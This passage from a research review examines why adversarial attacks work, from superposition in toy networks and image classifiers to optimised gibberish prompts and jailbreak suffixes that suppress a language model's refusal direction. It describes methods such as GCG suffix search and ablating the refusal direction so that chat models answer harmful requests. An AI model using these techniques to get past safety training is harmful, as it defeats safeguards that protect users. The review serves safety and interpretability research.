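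For an attack from class 1 to class 2 in the example, w_2 − w_1 is (−1, 1). Its dot products with the four class directions are −1, 1, 1 and −1. The best attack therefore lowers the evidence for classes 1 and 4 and raises it for classes 2 and 3, all by the same amount. The change from (1, 0.6, 0, 0) to (0.85, 0.75, 0.15, 0) did this, except that there was no evidence for class 4 to remove.

Stevinson and colleagues used cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, to compare the predicted attacks with those found by a gradient search. The average similarity was 0.97 with 6 classes in 2 dimensions, 0.96 with 30 classes in 10 dimensions, and 0.92 with 90 classes in 30 dimensions. For random directions, it was about 0.

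These figures are less impressive because the network was linear. In a linear network, the gradient of the gap between two scores is the predicted vector itself, so a search that follows gradients should find something close to it. Square Attack, a search that does not use gradients, is a more independent test. Its attacks on the largest network had a similarity of 0.55 with the prediction, which is well above chance but far from a perfect match.

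The interventions are better evidence. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, it learned perpendicular directions, and 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples. When the researchers forced one class's direction to stay perpendicular to the others, attacks between the other classes did not change the evidence for that class.

Their results also help address the confounder. Accuracy under attack was 11.1% with eight classes in two dimensions and 87.2% with ten classes in five dimensions. The second network was much more robust even though it had more classes to exploit, which is what we would expect if overlap matters more than the number of features.

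The attack depends on how the classes are arranged, not just on the number of dimensions. Suppose a network represents three classes in two dimensions, with class 1 at (1, 0), class 2 at (0, 1) and class 3 halfway between them at (0.71, 0.71). The direction from class 1 to class 2 is (−1, 1), and its dot product with class 3 is 0, so changing the evidence for class 3 doesn't help an attack from class 1 to class 2. If we move class 3 to (0.71, −0.71), the dot product becomes −1.41, and lowering the evidence for class 3 becomes one of the most effective ways to attack.

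### Why would an attack work on another network?

Rotating a whole arrangement leaves the overlaps unchanged, so the same attack still works, but rearranging the classes relative to one another changes the overlaps. Attacks should therefore transfer between networks that have learned the same arrangement up to a rotation, and fail otherwise.

Stevinson and colleagues tested this by varying which classes' evidence tended to appear together in the training data. For each version of the data, they compared 45 pairs of networks that started from different random values. When the evidence for each class was independent, the networks learned different arrangements, and 5% of attacks transferred between them. When the evidence came in linked pairs, 33% transferred. When each class tended to appear with its neighbours in a fixed circular order, the networks learned nearly the same arrangement, and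 98% of attacks transferred.

Superposition can therefore produce both kinds of attack that researchers distinguished in the debate about images. When the evidence is independent, the arrangement of features depends on the random starting values, so an attack exploits an accident of one network, but when the evidence is strongly correlated, the attack exploits structure that any similar network would learn from the same data. Knowing that an attack works through interference is therefore not enough to settle the learned-structure claim.

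Gorton and Lewis think superposition can also explain why Ilyas and colleagues' second classifier learned useful things from wrongly labelled images. On their account, the alterations to the images activate mixtures of real features. This seems plausible for the four-class example, where the attack raises the evidence for class 2 as well as class 3. A classifier trained on these inputs, all labelled "class 2", would learn one true association and one false one. But they argue this from theory and did not repeat the experiment.

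### Do the predictions hold for image classifiers?

Stevinson and colleagues also trained vision transformers, a common type of image classifier, on the ten classes of CIFAR-10. They added a narrow layer, or bottleneck, just before the final scores. Everything the classifier uses to choose a class must pass through this layer, so its width limits how far apart the class directions can be.

When an attack makes the model classify a truck as a car, the class directions predict side effects on the scores of the other eight classes. In one case, the attack also pushed the image towards "ship" and away from "horse". The researchers correlated the predicted side effects with how the pixel changes affected each class's score. They left out the original and target classes because an attack changes those scores by design.

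| Dimensions in the bottleneck | Average overlap between class directions | Correlation between predicted and measured side effects | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 57.6% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.81 | 78.2% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.59 | 87.5% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 89.1% | 13.8% |

As predicted, the correlation falls as the bottleneck widens. But arithmetic partly explains the high correlation at the narrowest bottleneck. When all ten scores depend on the same two numbers, an attack that changes two scores usually determines how the other eight change.

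The last column fits the superposition account less well. Widening the bottleneck removed most of the overlap between class directions, but accuracy under attack rose by only about two percentage points. Stevinson and colleagues reasonably argue from these figures that vulnerability is not simply a lack of capacity, since accuracy on blurred or noisy images rose from 50.2% to 77.2% as the bottleneck widened. In the toy network, removing the overlap stopped the attacks altogether, but here removing most of it made almost no difference. The image classifiers must have had other weaknesses, perhaps including overlap in earlier layers, where the feature directions are unknown. Stevinson and colleagues also say that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability but not necessary, and that attacks exploit whichever weakness needs the smallest change.

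Overlap can matter even without a deliberate bottleneck. Weight decay, a standard setting that keeps a network's weights small, also compresses what the network stores. Stronger weight decay reduced the effective number of dimensions from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

Networks with different random starting values arranged the classes similarly, with similar-looking ones such as cats and dogs close together. When the researchers instead started from a model that had already trained on millions of other images and could classify CIFAR-10 almost perfectly, the order of the classes varied randomly from one run to the next. The consistent arrangements seem to have come from classes that were hard for the networks to distinguish.

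### Does adversarial training reduce superposition?

If overlap is a major cause of vulnerability, training a network to resist attacks should reduce the overlap. Gorton and Lewis tested this in ResNet18, an image classifier much larger than their toy networks. They couldn't measure superposition directly, so they used sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns a large dictionary of directions and rebuilds each activation from just a few of them. More superposition should make the rebuilt activations less accurate. The autoencoders rebuilt activations more accurately for more robust versions of ResNet18, which fits the prediction.

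This evidence is indirect, because anything that makes activations more regular could also make them easier to rebuild. Gorton and Lewis could not think of an alternative explanation, but one possibility is that adversarially trained classifiers use less of the fine detail in an image. That might make the classifiers' activations simpler even if the directions don't overlap any less.

In the last part of the network, the autoencoder also used an average of 351 dictionary entries for images altered by a multi-step attack, compared with 126 for clean images. The increase might come from interference spreading through the network, or an autoencoder might need more entries to describe any activation unlike those it was trained on.

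Bereska and colleagues measured superposition differently and got a mixed result. They work out what share p_i of the total activation each dictionary entry accounts for, and then calculate the effective number of features:

F = exp(−Σ p_i log p_i)

Four entries with equal shares give F = 4. If one entry accounts for 97% and the other three for 1% each, F is about 1.2. Dividing F by the number of neurons gives the amount of superposition.

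Adversarial training increased F by up to 100% in networks that separated two classes and cut it by up to 60% in networks that separated ten. Wider networks tended to gain features and narrower ones to lose them. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, F fell by up to half in the early layers but rose up to fourfold in the deep ones. Bereska and colleagues suggest that a network with spare capacity becomes robust by adding defensive features, while one without it has to give features up. Gorton and Lewis's networks classified ImageNet images, a much harder task than CIFAR-10, so the two results may be compatible.

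By this measure, robust networks do not always have less superposition. A weaker version of that prediction could still be true, because F is only a count of features and does not show which of them overlap. A network could store more features and still have little overlap among the ones that affect a decision. The count also depends on how well the autoencoder has found the features.

If narrow layers force features to overlap more, deep and narrow networks should be easier to attack than shallow and wide ones with the same accuracy and number of parameters, but experiments have found the opposite. Defenders of the superposition account reply that two networks with the same features and the same total number of neurons should have similar amounts of superposition, whatever their shape. Critics answer that a narrow layer still has to fit more information into each neuron. Because the comparison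 changes both depth and width, it is weak evidence about the effect of either. Stevinson and colleagues' bottleneck experiment varied only the width of one layer, and accuracy under attack hardly changed.

### What if most neurons have only one job?

Much of the evidence for superposition in real networks comes from neurons that respond to unrelated things. One famous neuron in InceptionV1, an early image classifier, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Several studies from 2026 challenge this evidence. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that InceptionV1's late layers looked incoherent because of design problems and weak tools, rather than superposition. Ordinary design improvements made 99% to 100% of the neurons in its last layer easy to interpret, without changing the network's size or training data. Cammarata also estimates that about 90% of neurons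 in a language model have one main job, if positive and negative activations are counted separately.

Other groups have reached similar conclusions. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that neurons describe a language model's activity as sparsely as the features that autoencoders learn. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied both what makes a neuron fire and what it adds to the model's output. One neuron fires for two seemingly unrelated questions, one about a password-cracking tool and one about the author of a Gospel, and adds "John" in both cases. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

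These findings weaken the argument that confusing neurons prove superposition, but they do not rule out interference. Two neurons that each have one job can still add overlapping directions to a language model's running vector. In Llama 3 8B, as Stevinson and colleagues point out, that vector has 4,096 dimensions. The model uses it to score more than 128,000 tokens, so the directions for those tokens cannot all be perpendicular.

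A survey of ordinary text can also miss the interference that an attacker would use. In the four-class example, if no ordinary input contained evidence for both class 1 and class 3, the two would not appear to interfere until someone combined them.

Interference also depends on how many neurons are active together, because it is a sum over all the active features. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, found that neurons in language models are sparse. When they kept only 320 of 4,096 neurons in one model's active parts, its prediction error rose by 2.9%. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, applied the same limit to 23 models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed grew about twentyfold. Larger models therefore have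 more features that could interfere, although they also have more dimensions to keep them apart.

A more direct test would be to attack the redesigned image classifiers whose neurons Cammarata finds easy to interpret. If the mixing of concepts in neurons is an important weakness, these classifiers should be harder to fool than InceptionV1.

### Is there any evidence from text?

The experiments so far attacked toy networks and image classifiers. In *Signal in the Noise*, Gong, Lai and colleagues (2025) tested interference in language models, although not with optimised strings. They chose pairs of autoencoder features with unrelated descriptions but overlapping directions in two small models, Pythia-70M and GPT-2-Small. Pushing the activations along one feature's direction made words related to the other feature more likely to come next, and the effect grew with the overlap.

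A variation on this experiment is harder to explain. Gong and colleagues also pushed the activations along gradients computed from words that strongly activate the interfering feature. The effects were about ten times larger but depended much less on the overlap. Words for the target feature also worked less well than words for the interfering ones, though they should have worked best if interference were the whole explanation.

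The closest comparison with a jailbreak suffix is an experiment that put short pieces of text in front of a prompt. The text was chosen because it activated interfering features in both small models, and was then tried on larger ones. In Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, text for features that overlap with science put science-related tokens among the 30 most likely next tokens 48.2% of the time, compared with 42.2% for random text. For locations, the figures were 28.2% and 24.5%. In Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, the science text had no clear effect (20.4% against 20.2%), and several other types of feature did not clearly transfer either. These are small changes in the next token, much smaller than overturning a refusal.

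Some overlapping features were more closely related than they seemed. Gong and colleagues had two language models judge about 459,000 overlapping pairs, and 27.7% were rated plausibly connected by at least one model. In a separate test, the researchers matched two pairs for similarity of description and had a model choose the more closely related pair. It chose the pair with more overlap 64.3% of the time. Some interference may therefore reflect real associations that aren't obvious.

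### What could we learn from an attack?

An attack that works through interference reveals something about how the network arranges its features, but its content may not resemble the feature it affects. Suppose classes 1, 2 and 3 in the example are cat, dog and truck. The attack makes the classifier mistake a cat for a dog, partly by adding evidence for a truck. The truck evidence helps because the classifier stores "truck" opposite "cat", but someone who studied the attack might wrongly conclude that the classifier confuses trucks with dogs.

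A single attack can't distinguish between these two explanations. If "truck" were at (0, 1), the same place as "dog", its dot product with (−1, 1) would still be 1, and the predicted attack would be identical. Testing an attack from dog to truck would show which explanation is right, because the classifier couldn't distinguish the two if they were in the same place. Working out a whole arrangement would take many such comparisons, and we would first need to know what the features were.

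On this account, each token in a jailbreak suffix would slightly activate several features whose directions overlap with the refusal direction, and together these small effects would move the activation far enough to prevent a refusal. The names and punctuation marks in the suffix would not need to relate to compliance or to one another, so the mechanism claim could be true even if the meaning claim were false.

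Researchers could test this by measuring the overlaps on ordinary text, predicting which tokens should weaken refusal, and checking whether a search picks those tokens. The prediction might well be poor even if the account is right, because the formula for the best attack assumes a linear network and an attacker who can make changes of any size. Replacing a token changes its vector all at once, and the effect passes through many nonlinear layers.

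## Do unreadable strings mean anything to a language model?

An unreadable string might work because it carries content for the model, as a plain English instruction does. Jailbreak suffixes are a poor test of this meaning claim because nobody knows what a given suffix should mean. Harmless targets are better. If researchers search for a string that has the same effect as "Describe the star formation process", they know what content to look for and can compare the string with the sentence.

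A successful string could carry the content of the sentence in a form that people can't read. It could also contain enough words from the sentence for the model to guess the rest, or it could produce the right output through computations that ordinary text doesn't trigger.

### Evil twins

Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023), in *Prompts have evil twins*, searched for strings that imitate readable prompts. They call these strings evil twins: "twins" because they have nearly the same effect as the prompt, and "evil" because they are unintelligible. To measure how similar the effects are, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the continuations that a model would write after each prompt:

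d(p* ‖ p) = E[ log P(d | p*) − log P(d | p) ]

Here p* is the readable prompt, p is the string, and d is a continuation that the model writes after p*. E is the average over such continuations. The formula measures how much less probable the model's answers to the readable prompt would be, on average, after the string. The divergence is zero only if each continuation is as probable after the string as after the readable prompt.

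Melamed and colleagues estimated the average from 100 sampled answers per prompt. The term log P(d | p*) doesn't depend on the string, so the string with the lowest divergence is the one that makes the 100 answers most probable. GCG can search for this string if its loss is computed on those answers instead of on the opening words of a compliant reply.

For the star formation prompt, the search on Vicuna-7B found a string that begins "Produ bundcules" and ends "cation of stars efect". Its divergence was 4.4, so the sampled answers were typically about 80 times less probable after the string than after the original prompt. That is a small difference for answers many tokens long. Given the same 100 answers, GPT-4 reconstructed the prompt as "What leads to the creation of new stars?" This reconstruction had a divergence of 16.3, which corresponds to a factor of about 12 million.

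Across 100 prompts, the search beat GPT-4's guess 92% of the time when it started from that guess. When it started from arbitrary tokens, it won only 54% of the time, so much of its advantage came from starting with readable words. But most people would say that GPT-4 had recovered the meaning of the star prompt. KL divergence penalises any change in how the answers are worded or laid out, so a string can score better than a good paraphrase by reproducing the style of the answers more closely.

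The twins also worked on other models of the time. Melamed and colleagues gave 100 twins optimised on Vicuna-7B to a range of chatbots and had GPT-4 rate whether each response answered the original prompt. Gemini Pro got the top rating for 75 of them, GPT-4 for 62 and Claude 3 Haiku for 36, compared with 71 for Vicuna-7B. Transfer on this scale makes it unlikely that the twins exploit a quirk of one model. But it doesn't show whether they work through hidden content or leftover words, because any capable model could infer what a prompt containing "of stars efect" is about.

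### Which outputs can a string produce?

In *Talking Nonsense*, Cherepanova and Zou (2024) used GCG for a stricter task, searching for 20-token strings that would make a chatbot output an exact target text. They tried 800 targets from Wikipedia, news headlines, company emails and a collection of harmful statements. The search succeeded for 66% of the Wikipedia sentences and 35% of the emails on Vicuna-7B, and for 40% and 20% on Llama-2-7B.

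The search succeeded much more often on short targets. For targets of up to 10 tokens, it succeeded 91% of the time on Vicuna-7B and 71% on Llama-2-7B. For targets of more than 22 tokens, those rates fell below 20% and 10%. Predictability seemed to matter too. The models were easier to steer towards collections of text to which they already assigned high probability, although Cherepanova and Zou saw no clear trend for individual sentences. The success rate fell below 3% when the target was a random series of tokens.

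The last result is evidence against one version of the meaning claim, that a string is a code spelling out the output token by token. If it were, random targets should be about as easy to produce as sensible ones of the same length. The strings seem instead to push a model towards text it was already fairly likely to produce. Consistent with this, the search extracted facts about Harry Potter from Llama-2-7B in 66% of cases, but in only 36% from a version that other researchers had fine-tuned to forget the books.

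Harmful statements were the easiest targets, with success rates of 81% on Vicuna-7B and 55% on Llama-2-7B. Cherepanova and Zou suggest that safety training doesn't extend to inputs as unusual as these. The harmful statements were also more predictable to the models than most of the other targets, which may explain some of the difference.

On average, only about 2 of the 20 tokens in a string also appeared in its target, and strings that shared more tokens with the target were no more successful. Some of the other tokens were indirectly related to the target. Strings for Wikipedia sentences often contained "wiki" or "ipedia", although neither appeared in the targets, and strings for headlines sometimes contained "news" or "title". Naming a source makes text from that source more likely. A person might have thought of the same trick, which works because "wiki" has roughly its usual meaning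 for the model.

The strings were also fragile. Removing or replacing a single token broke more than 70% of them, and removing the punctuation broke 97%. By Yetman's standard, a state that represents something should support robust behaviour, and an English instruction normally still works without a comma. However, Cherepanova and Zou counted a string as broken if the output no longer contained the exact target, so some broken strings may have produced something close to it.

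### Why are the strings unreadable?

If a model could extract content only from unreadable strings, that would suggest a private language. But readable prompts can often do the same job. Nando Tezoh, Umar and colleagues (2026), in *BayesPrompt*, added a second term to the usual loss:

loss = −log P(a | q) − log P(q)

Here a is the desired answer and q is the prompt. The second term penalizes improbable prompts. They then sampled prompts for 371 answers to trivia questions, using a small Llama model. For "Roger Federer", they got "who won the world's best men's player award in 2018 tennis wikipedia page", while ordinary GCG produced a jumble of code and word fragments. The readable prompts made the answers slightly less probable than the original questions did, and GCG's strings made them more probable.

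When Nando Tezoh and colleagues added the extra term to GCG and started from random tokens, the results were still mostly gibberish. They became much more readable when the search started from a draft question written by a model trained to work backwards from answers. In the evil twins experiments, a similar penalty made the strings easier to read but less faithful to the original prompt. A string's readability therefore depends heavily on the loss and the starting point, so its unreadability is weak evidence about how the model processes language.

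Which tokens appear in a string may also be partly luck. *Prompts have evil twins* describes one string per search, but there may be many others nearly as good. *Why is prompting hard?* (2025) tests every prompt up to a given length on small networks that predict sequences of zeros and ones. Many prompts were almost as good as the best one, and the number of near-ties grew with the maximum length. When prompts could have at most five digits, the best prompt for the network was usually the theoretically correct one. When longer prompts were allowed, the best prompt differed more from the theoretically correct one, and its proportion of ones became inconsistent. Prompts for a language model can use tens of thousands of tokens instead of two digits, so near-ties are probably far more common.

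### Which tokens do the work?

Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024), in *Evil twins are not that evil*, used GCG to find 208 strings of 10 tokens, each of which made Pythia-6.9B write exactly the same continuation as a passage from Wikipedia did. They then deleted tokens from each string one at a time for as long as the output stayed the same.

The strings could be shortened in 73% of cases, by an average of 2.6 tokens. Many of the deleted tokens were digits, punctuation marks or pieces of code. The search has to fill a fixed number of slots, so some of the gibberish is probably padding.

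The last token was almost always necessary. Most pairs of neighbouring tokens within the strings never occur in Pythia's training data, but the pair formed by a string's last token and the output's first token is about as common as a typical pair in ordinary text. The last token therefore seems to lead into the output as a word in ordinary text leads into the next.

Rakotonirina and colleagues next replaced each remaining token with each of 10,000 common tokens. For 76% of the tokens, at least one replacement left the output unchanged. Half the tokens had 15 or fewer such substitutes, but the average was 303, because some could be replaced with almost anything. The researchers call the interchangeable tokens fillers and the more specific ones keywords. Substitutes for keywords tended to be related to them in meaning. For example, "Irish" could replace "Ireland", and "Iran" could replace "Tehran".

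Some replacements changed the output as we would expect if each part of a string contributed its own meaning. For example, replacing "Phoenix" with "Toronto" in one string changed "the largest city in Arizona" to "the largest city in Canada". But only about 3% of replacements changed exactly one word of the output, and the pattern among those was weak. The new token was closer in meaning to the new output word than to the old one in 59% of those cases, while the token it replaced was closer to the new output word in 48%.

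Natural text shows the same patterns. When Rakotonirina and colleagues applied the same method to the original Wikipedia passages, they could delete an average of 24 tokens out of 39 without changing the output. The passages also had fillers, keywords and a last token that could not be removed. Pythia therefore seems to process optimised strings in an exaggerated version of the way it processes English. The resemblance is weaker in OLMo-7B-Instruct, the only model in the study trained to follow instructions. Only 27% of its optimised strings had a token that could be deleted without changing the output, compared with 92% of its natural prompts.

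The order of a string's tokens also matters. Rakotonirina and colleagues shuffled the tokens and scored the new output with BLEU, which measures how much of its wording matches a reference text on a scale from 0 to 1. The average was 0.03 when they shuffled every token and 0.06 when they left the last one in place. Natural prompts scored no higher, at 0.02 and 0.03. Order may matter because the strings contain short runs of tokens, such as the pieces of a single word, that have to stay together.

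Melamed and colleagues found that the importance of token order varied between models. Shuffling changed the behaviour of Pythia and Phi-2 less for evil twins than for the original sentences, but for Mistral-7B the twins were usually more sensitive. They also replaced tokens with a placeholder for unknown words, which generally disrupted the twins more than the original sentences. Most of these replacements should have been harmless if the twins' effect depended on only a few keywords.

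This result is compatible with the long lists of harmless substitutes because the two tests differ. If only 15 of 10,000 candidates can replace a token without breaking the string, a placeholder will probably break it. Together, the results suggest that a string depends on most of its tokens, but often only on some loose property of each.

In their later work, *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, Melamed and colleagues gave each token an influence score:

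s_i = d(p ‖ p₋ᵢ)

Here p₋ᵢ is the string without token *i*, and d is the KL divergence as before. A high score means that deleting the token changes the model's behaviour a lot. They applied this measure to 17 openly available models with up to 3 billion parameters, and to a small model they had trained on children's stories. The small model's tokens were whole words and punctuation marks, so its strings could not contain word fragments.

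One token usually had far more influence than the rest, and it was often a punctuation mark. In the children's story model, one string imitated the sentence "Tom was nice and they played together in the grass." The full stop at the end of the string scored 16.2, and the next most influential token, "Bee", scored 2.8. The full stop was also the most influential token in the original sentence, at 14.8, but "Tom" came second there with 7.7. The string also contained "Tom", but not among its three most influential tokens, so a word left over from the original sentence can evidently have little influence in the string.

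Apart from punctuation, the influential tokens were mostly nouns in both natural and optimised prompts. The two kinds of prompt differed more in their overall vocabulary, with the optimised ones containing more rare tokens and a more even distribution of tokens. On a scale where 1 means that every token is equally common, the optimised prompts for Pythia-1.4B scored 0.93 and the natural ones 0.80. This would make sense if many positions in the optimised prompts can hold almost any token.

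### Is there a separate route through the network?

Kervadec, Franzon and Baroni (2023), in *Unnatural language processing*, looked for differences inside the model. They asked two OPT models, with 350 million and 1.3 billion parameters, to complete facts such as which continent a place belongs to. Some prompts were templates written by people, and others were five-token strings from AutoPrompt. A third kind were vectors that the researchers optimised directly and that didn't have to correspond to any tokens. In the larger model, accuracy was 29% with the human templates, 46% with the strings and 58% with the free vectors.

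Kervadec and colleagues then recorded which neurons each prompt activated. On a scale from 0 to 100, the overlap in activated neurons was 33 to 66 between prompts of the same kind and 13 to 26 between prompts of different kinds. Neurons typical of the human templates responded to ordinary words, while those typical of the strings responded more to code, symbols and word fragments. They concluded that the models had developed a distinct pathway for unnatural text as a side effect of training.

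There is some reason to doubt this. Only four neurons in each model met the strict criteria for being "typical" of the strings. The overlap between human and optimised prompts also tended to be higher in the larger model, whose string-related neurons responded to more regular words. Low overlap might also occur between an English sentence and a readable prompt written as computer code. Without that comparison, we can't tell whether the strings are processed in an unusual way or just resemble code. Kervadec and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how the neurons they found contribute to the right answers.

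They also repeated the search on untrained copies of the larger model, where the strings achieved 0% accuracy in nearly every case. So the search can't simply write the answers into the string. But an untrained network has no knowledge of geography to retrieve, and no five-token prompt could supply it. The control therefore can't show whether the strings exploit something the trained model has learned about language or an accident of its weights.

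The probe experiment in the later study by Melamed and colleagues is a better test because it includes a causal intervention. Probes could tell optimised prompts from natural ones, but zeroing the most informative values disrupted both kinds about equally in most layers. To choose those values, Melamed and colleagues ranked the values in the last token's activation by how much they differed between the two kinds of prompt:

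Δ_j = average of h_j over natural prompts − average of h_j over optimised prompts

Here h_j is the *j*-th value in the activation. As expected, probes did little better than chance at telling two groups of natural prompts apart. More surprisingly, they also did little better than chance at telling natural prompts from randomly generated ones. Cherepanova and Zou, by contrast, found that random, natural and optimised prompts formed separate clusters in the last layer of Llama-2-7B.

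Melamed and colleagues measured the disruption by counting how many of the model's ten most likely next tokens stayed the same. Zeroing the values that best separate optimised prompts from natural ones disrupted both kinds of prompt more than zeroing random values did, so both kinds depend on those values. That might be because the ranking favours values that vary a lot, which are likely to matter for any text.

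This is evidence against a separate route, or at least against one that runs through those values. It isn't conclusive, because in the later layers of some models the optimised prompts seemed to be impaired more. A separate route could also depend on combinations of values that each differ only a little.

Melamed and colleagues also converted the activation at each layer into a prediction of the next token, then compared the predictions for each string with those for the prompt it imitated. In models trained to follow instructions, the predictions were similar in the early layers, diverged in the middle layers and converged again near the end. The agreement at the end is unsurprising because the search selected strings whose final predictions matched the prompt's. The divergence in the middle is more interesting, but we can't interpret it without knowing how much the predictions for two readable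 paraphrases diverge.

### Can a model answer questions about an unreadable passage?

The best evidence for the meaning claim comes from strings that researchers optimised for one task and then used for another. Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, started with a readable passage, shuffled its words and inserted special characters. They then swapped tokens to increase the probability that a model would reconstruct the original passage:

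maximise Σ_M Σ_t log P_M(S | x, t)

Here S is the original passage, x is the string, M is either Mistral-7B or Vicuna-7B, and t is a reconstruction task, such as an instruction to translate the string into natural language. Summing over M and t favors strings that work for both models and every task.

Duan and colleagues gave the finished strings to models as background information and asked questions about them in plain English. One set of questions concerned 100 short passages about invented companies and people, so the models could not already know the answers. The other consisted of 100 simple arithmetic problems. As a control, they used the starting point of the search, in which the original words were shuffled and mixed with special characters. These are the average accuracies for five models that played no part in the search, including GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B:

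| Passage given to the model | Questions about invented facts | Simple arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.98 | 0.88 |
| Shuffled words with special characters | 0.54 | 0.27 |
| Optimised string | 0.80 | 0.54 |

The control shows that a model can do a lot with leftover words alone when the question is about a simple fact. But the optimised strings did much better, so the search must have added something useful. This benefit carried over to models from other developers. It also carried over from reconstruction to answering questions, as we would expect if the strings contained content.

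However, people may be able to understand what the search added. The optimised string for a passage about a 20% rise in GoldMine's share price still contains "stock", "price", "last", "week", "20%" and the company's name. A patient person could probably use it to answer a question about the passage. Testing people on the same strings would show how much of the improvement comes from content that people can't read.

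The size of the improvement also depends on the format. Duan and colleagues repeated the test as a dialogue, with the passage in one message and the question in the next. On arithmetic, Llama-3-8B's advantage from optimisation shrank from 32 percentage points to 9, partly because the model did better with the shuffled words.

In another comparison, they kept only the most influential tokens of each arithmetic problem. Even with 70% of the tokens, four models scored between 0.12 and 0.25, compared with 0.41 to 0.75 for the optimised strings. These low scores aren't fair evidence against the leftover-words explanation, because shortening a problem can remove information needed to solve it. In their example, the problem mentions a sea star with 14 arms, and the shortened version omits the 14, without which no reader could solve it.

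Duan and colleagues also found that deleting a token that came from the original passage usually changed the final activation more than deleting a piece of noise. As a model read the question that followed, its activations for the string became more like those for the original passage. They concluded that models pick out the keywords and use the question to infer how those keywords are related. They added that a model might treat the string differently in another context. An ordinary sentence about someone's salary, by contrast, has much the same content whatever question follows it, so the strings have at best part of the content of the originals.

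### Training on unreadable instructions

Duan and colleagues also tested whether models could learn from the strings. They took 1,000 instructions with high-quality answers, replaced each instruction with an optimised version, and fine-tuned three base models on the result. A judge preferred these models' answers to those of models trained on the readable instructions in 49.8% of cases for Llama-3-8B, 47.1% for Gemma-2-9B and 52.2% for Llama-3-70B, so the two kinds of training worked about equally well.

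That would be impressive if the instructions mattered much. To find out, Duan and colleagues trained further models with random tokens in place of the instructions, or with no instructions at all, and gave every model a collection of standard tests:

| Instructions used in training | Llama-3-8B, multiple choice | Llama-3-8B, free-form answers | Gemma-2-9B, all tests | Llama-3-70B, all tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
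| Readable | 0.545 | 0.583 | 0.605 | 0.760 |
| Optimised | 0.552 | 0.554 | 0.605 | 0.748 |
| Random tokens | 0.563 | 0.445 | 0.526 | 0.627 |
| None | 0.579 | 0.467 | 0.582 | 0.631 |

Llama-3-8B did best on multiple-choice questions when it had seen no instructions. Even readable instructions didn't help, so those scores can't be used to judge whether the optimised ones had any content. The free-form scores and the results for Llama-3-70B are more informative. In both, the optimised instructions were clearly better than either control, so the models must have learned something from them. But this experiment had no shuffled-words control, which would separate the effect of hidden content from that of leftover words.

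In a separate experiment, Duan and colleagues trained models on optimised arithmetic questions and tested them on new ones. Average accuracy was 31.8%, compared with 20.6% after training on the readable questions. The strings therefore have regularities that a model can learn and apply to strings it hasn't seen. These regularities could be a sort of grammar, or the models may just have become better at ignoring noise.

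### How much do leftover words explain?

In the most direct test, Duan and colleagues started the search without any of the original words and barred it from using them. They report much worse performance but give no figures. This suggests that the leftover words were essential to their results. Strings with purely hidden content may still be possible, because the search may have been too weak to find them from such a poor starting point.

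Cherepanova and Zou's searches produced working strings with few leftover words. They started from a row of exclamation marks, and the finished strings had little in common with their targets. But their task was easier in one respect, because a string only had to make one sentence likely, not convey facts that the model could then use to answer a question. The strings that seem to convey content are full of leftover words.

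The best evidence that these strings carry meaning comes from single tokens. "Phoenix", "stars" and "wiki" affect a model's output inside gibberish roughly as they do in ordinary English. There is much less evidence that the unreadable tokens combine into a message. A stricter experiment would exclude the original words, their synonyms and their translations from the string, then ask the model questions whose answers depend on how the facts relate to each other, such as who paid whom.

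Unlike these strings, a jailbreak suffix usually has no readable original from which words could be left over. Its target is also only a short compliant opening, which is closer to Cherepanova and Zou's task than to Duan and colleagues'. A suffix could therefore succeed without conveying anything, as long as it changes whatever normally leads the model to refuse.

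## Which internal features does a jailbreak suffix change?

To test the mechanism claim for jailbreak suffixes, researchers need an internal variable they can find without using a suffix. The best-studied candidate is the refusal direction.

### How do researchers find a refusal direction?

Arditi and colleagues started with a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones. At a given layer and token position, they computed

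r = average of h over harmful requests − average of h over harmless requests

Here h is the activation. They did this at every layer and at each template marker that follows a request, then kept the candidate that best controlled refusal on a separate set of requests.

They tested control with two interventions. One removes the direction from the model's activations:

h′ = h − (r̂ · h) r̂

Here r̂ is r scaled to length 1, and r̂ · h measures how far the activation h extends along r̂. If r̂ is (0.6, 0.8) and h is (5, 5), then r̂ · h is 7, and subtracting 7 × (0.6, 0.8) from h leaves (0.8, −0.6). The new activation has no component along r̂ and is otherwise unchanged. The other intervention adds r to the activations for a harmless request.

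Removing the direction made 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters answer harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. These models all date from 2024 or earlier, but researchers still use the method. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) applies a similar subtraction to Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B and checks the result by steering, but it compares refused requests with answered ones rather than harmful requests with harmless ones.

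### What does a suffix do to this direction?

Arditi and colleagues then took a suffix that reliably stopped a small model, Qwen 1.8B Chat, from refusing. They ran 128 harmful requests through the model on their own, with the suffix, and with random tokens of the same length as the suffix. In each case, they measured the cosine similarity between the refusal direction and the activation at the last token.

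The similarity was high for the harmful requests alone and stayed high with random suffixes. With the jailbreak suffix, it fell to about the level seen for harmless requests. Adding meaningless text to a prompt is therefore not enough to cause the drop.

This supports the mechanism claim because the researchers found the direction without using the attack. The averages included no jailbreak suffixes, and GCG's loss has no term for the direction. The invented chatbot with one odd token would have failed the same test. In that model, *u* is 0 for both harmful and harmless requests, so the subtraction would pick out *h*. The odd token doesn't change *h*.

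A drop in the last few layers would be less surprising than a drop in earlier layers. The activation at the last token determines the first word of the response, so a direction that separates refusals from answers in those last layers may partly separate "I cannot" from "Sure". Any suffix that made "Sure" more likely would then lower the reading, however it worked.

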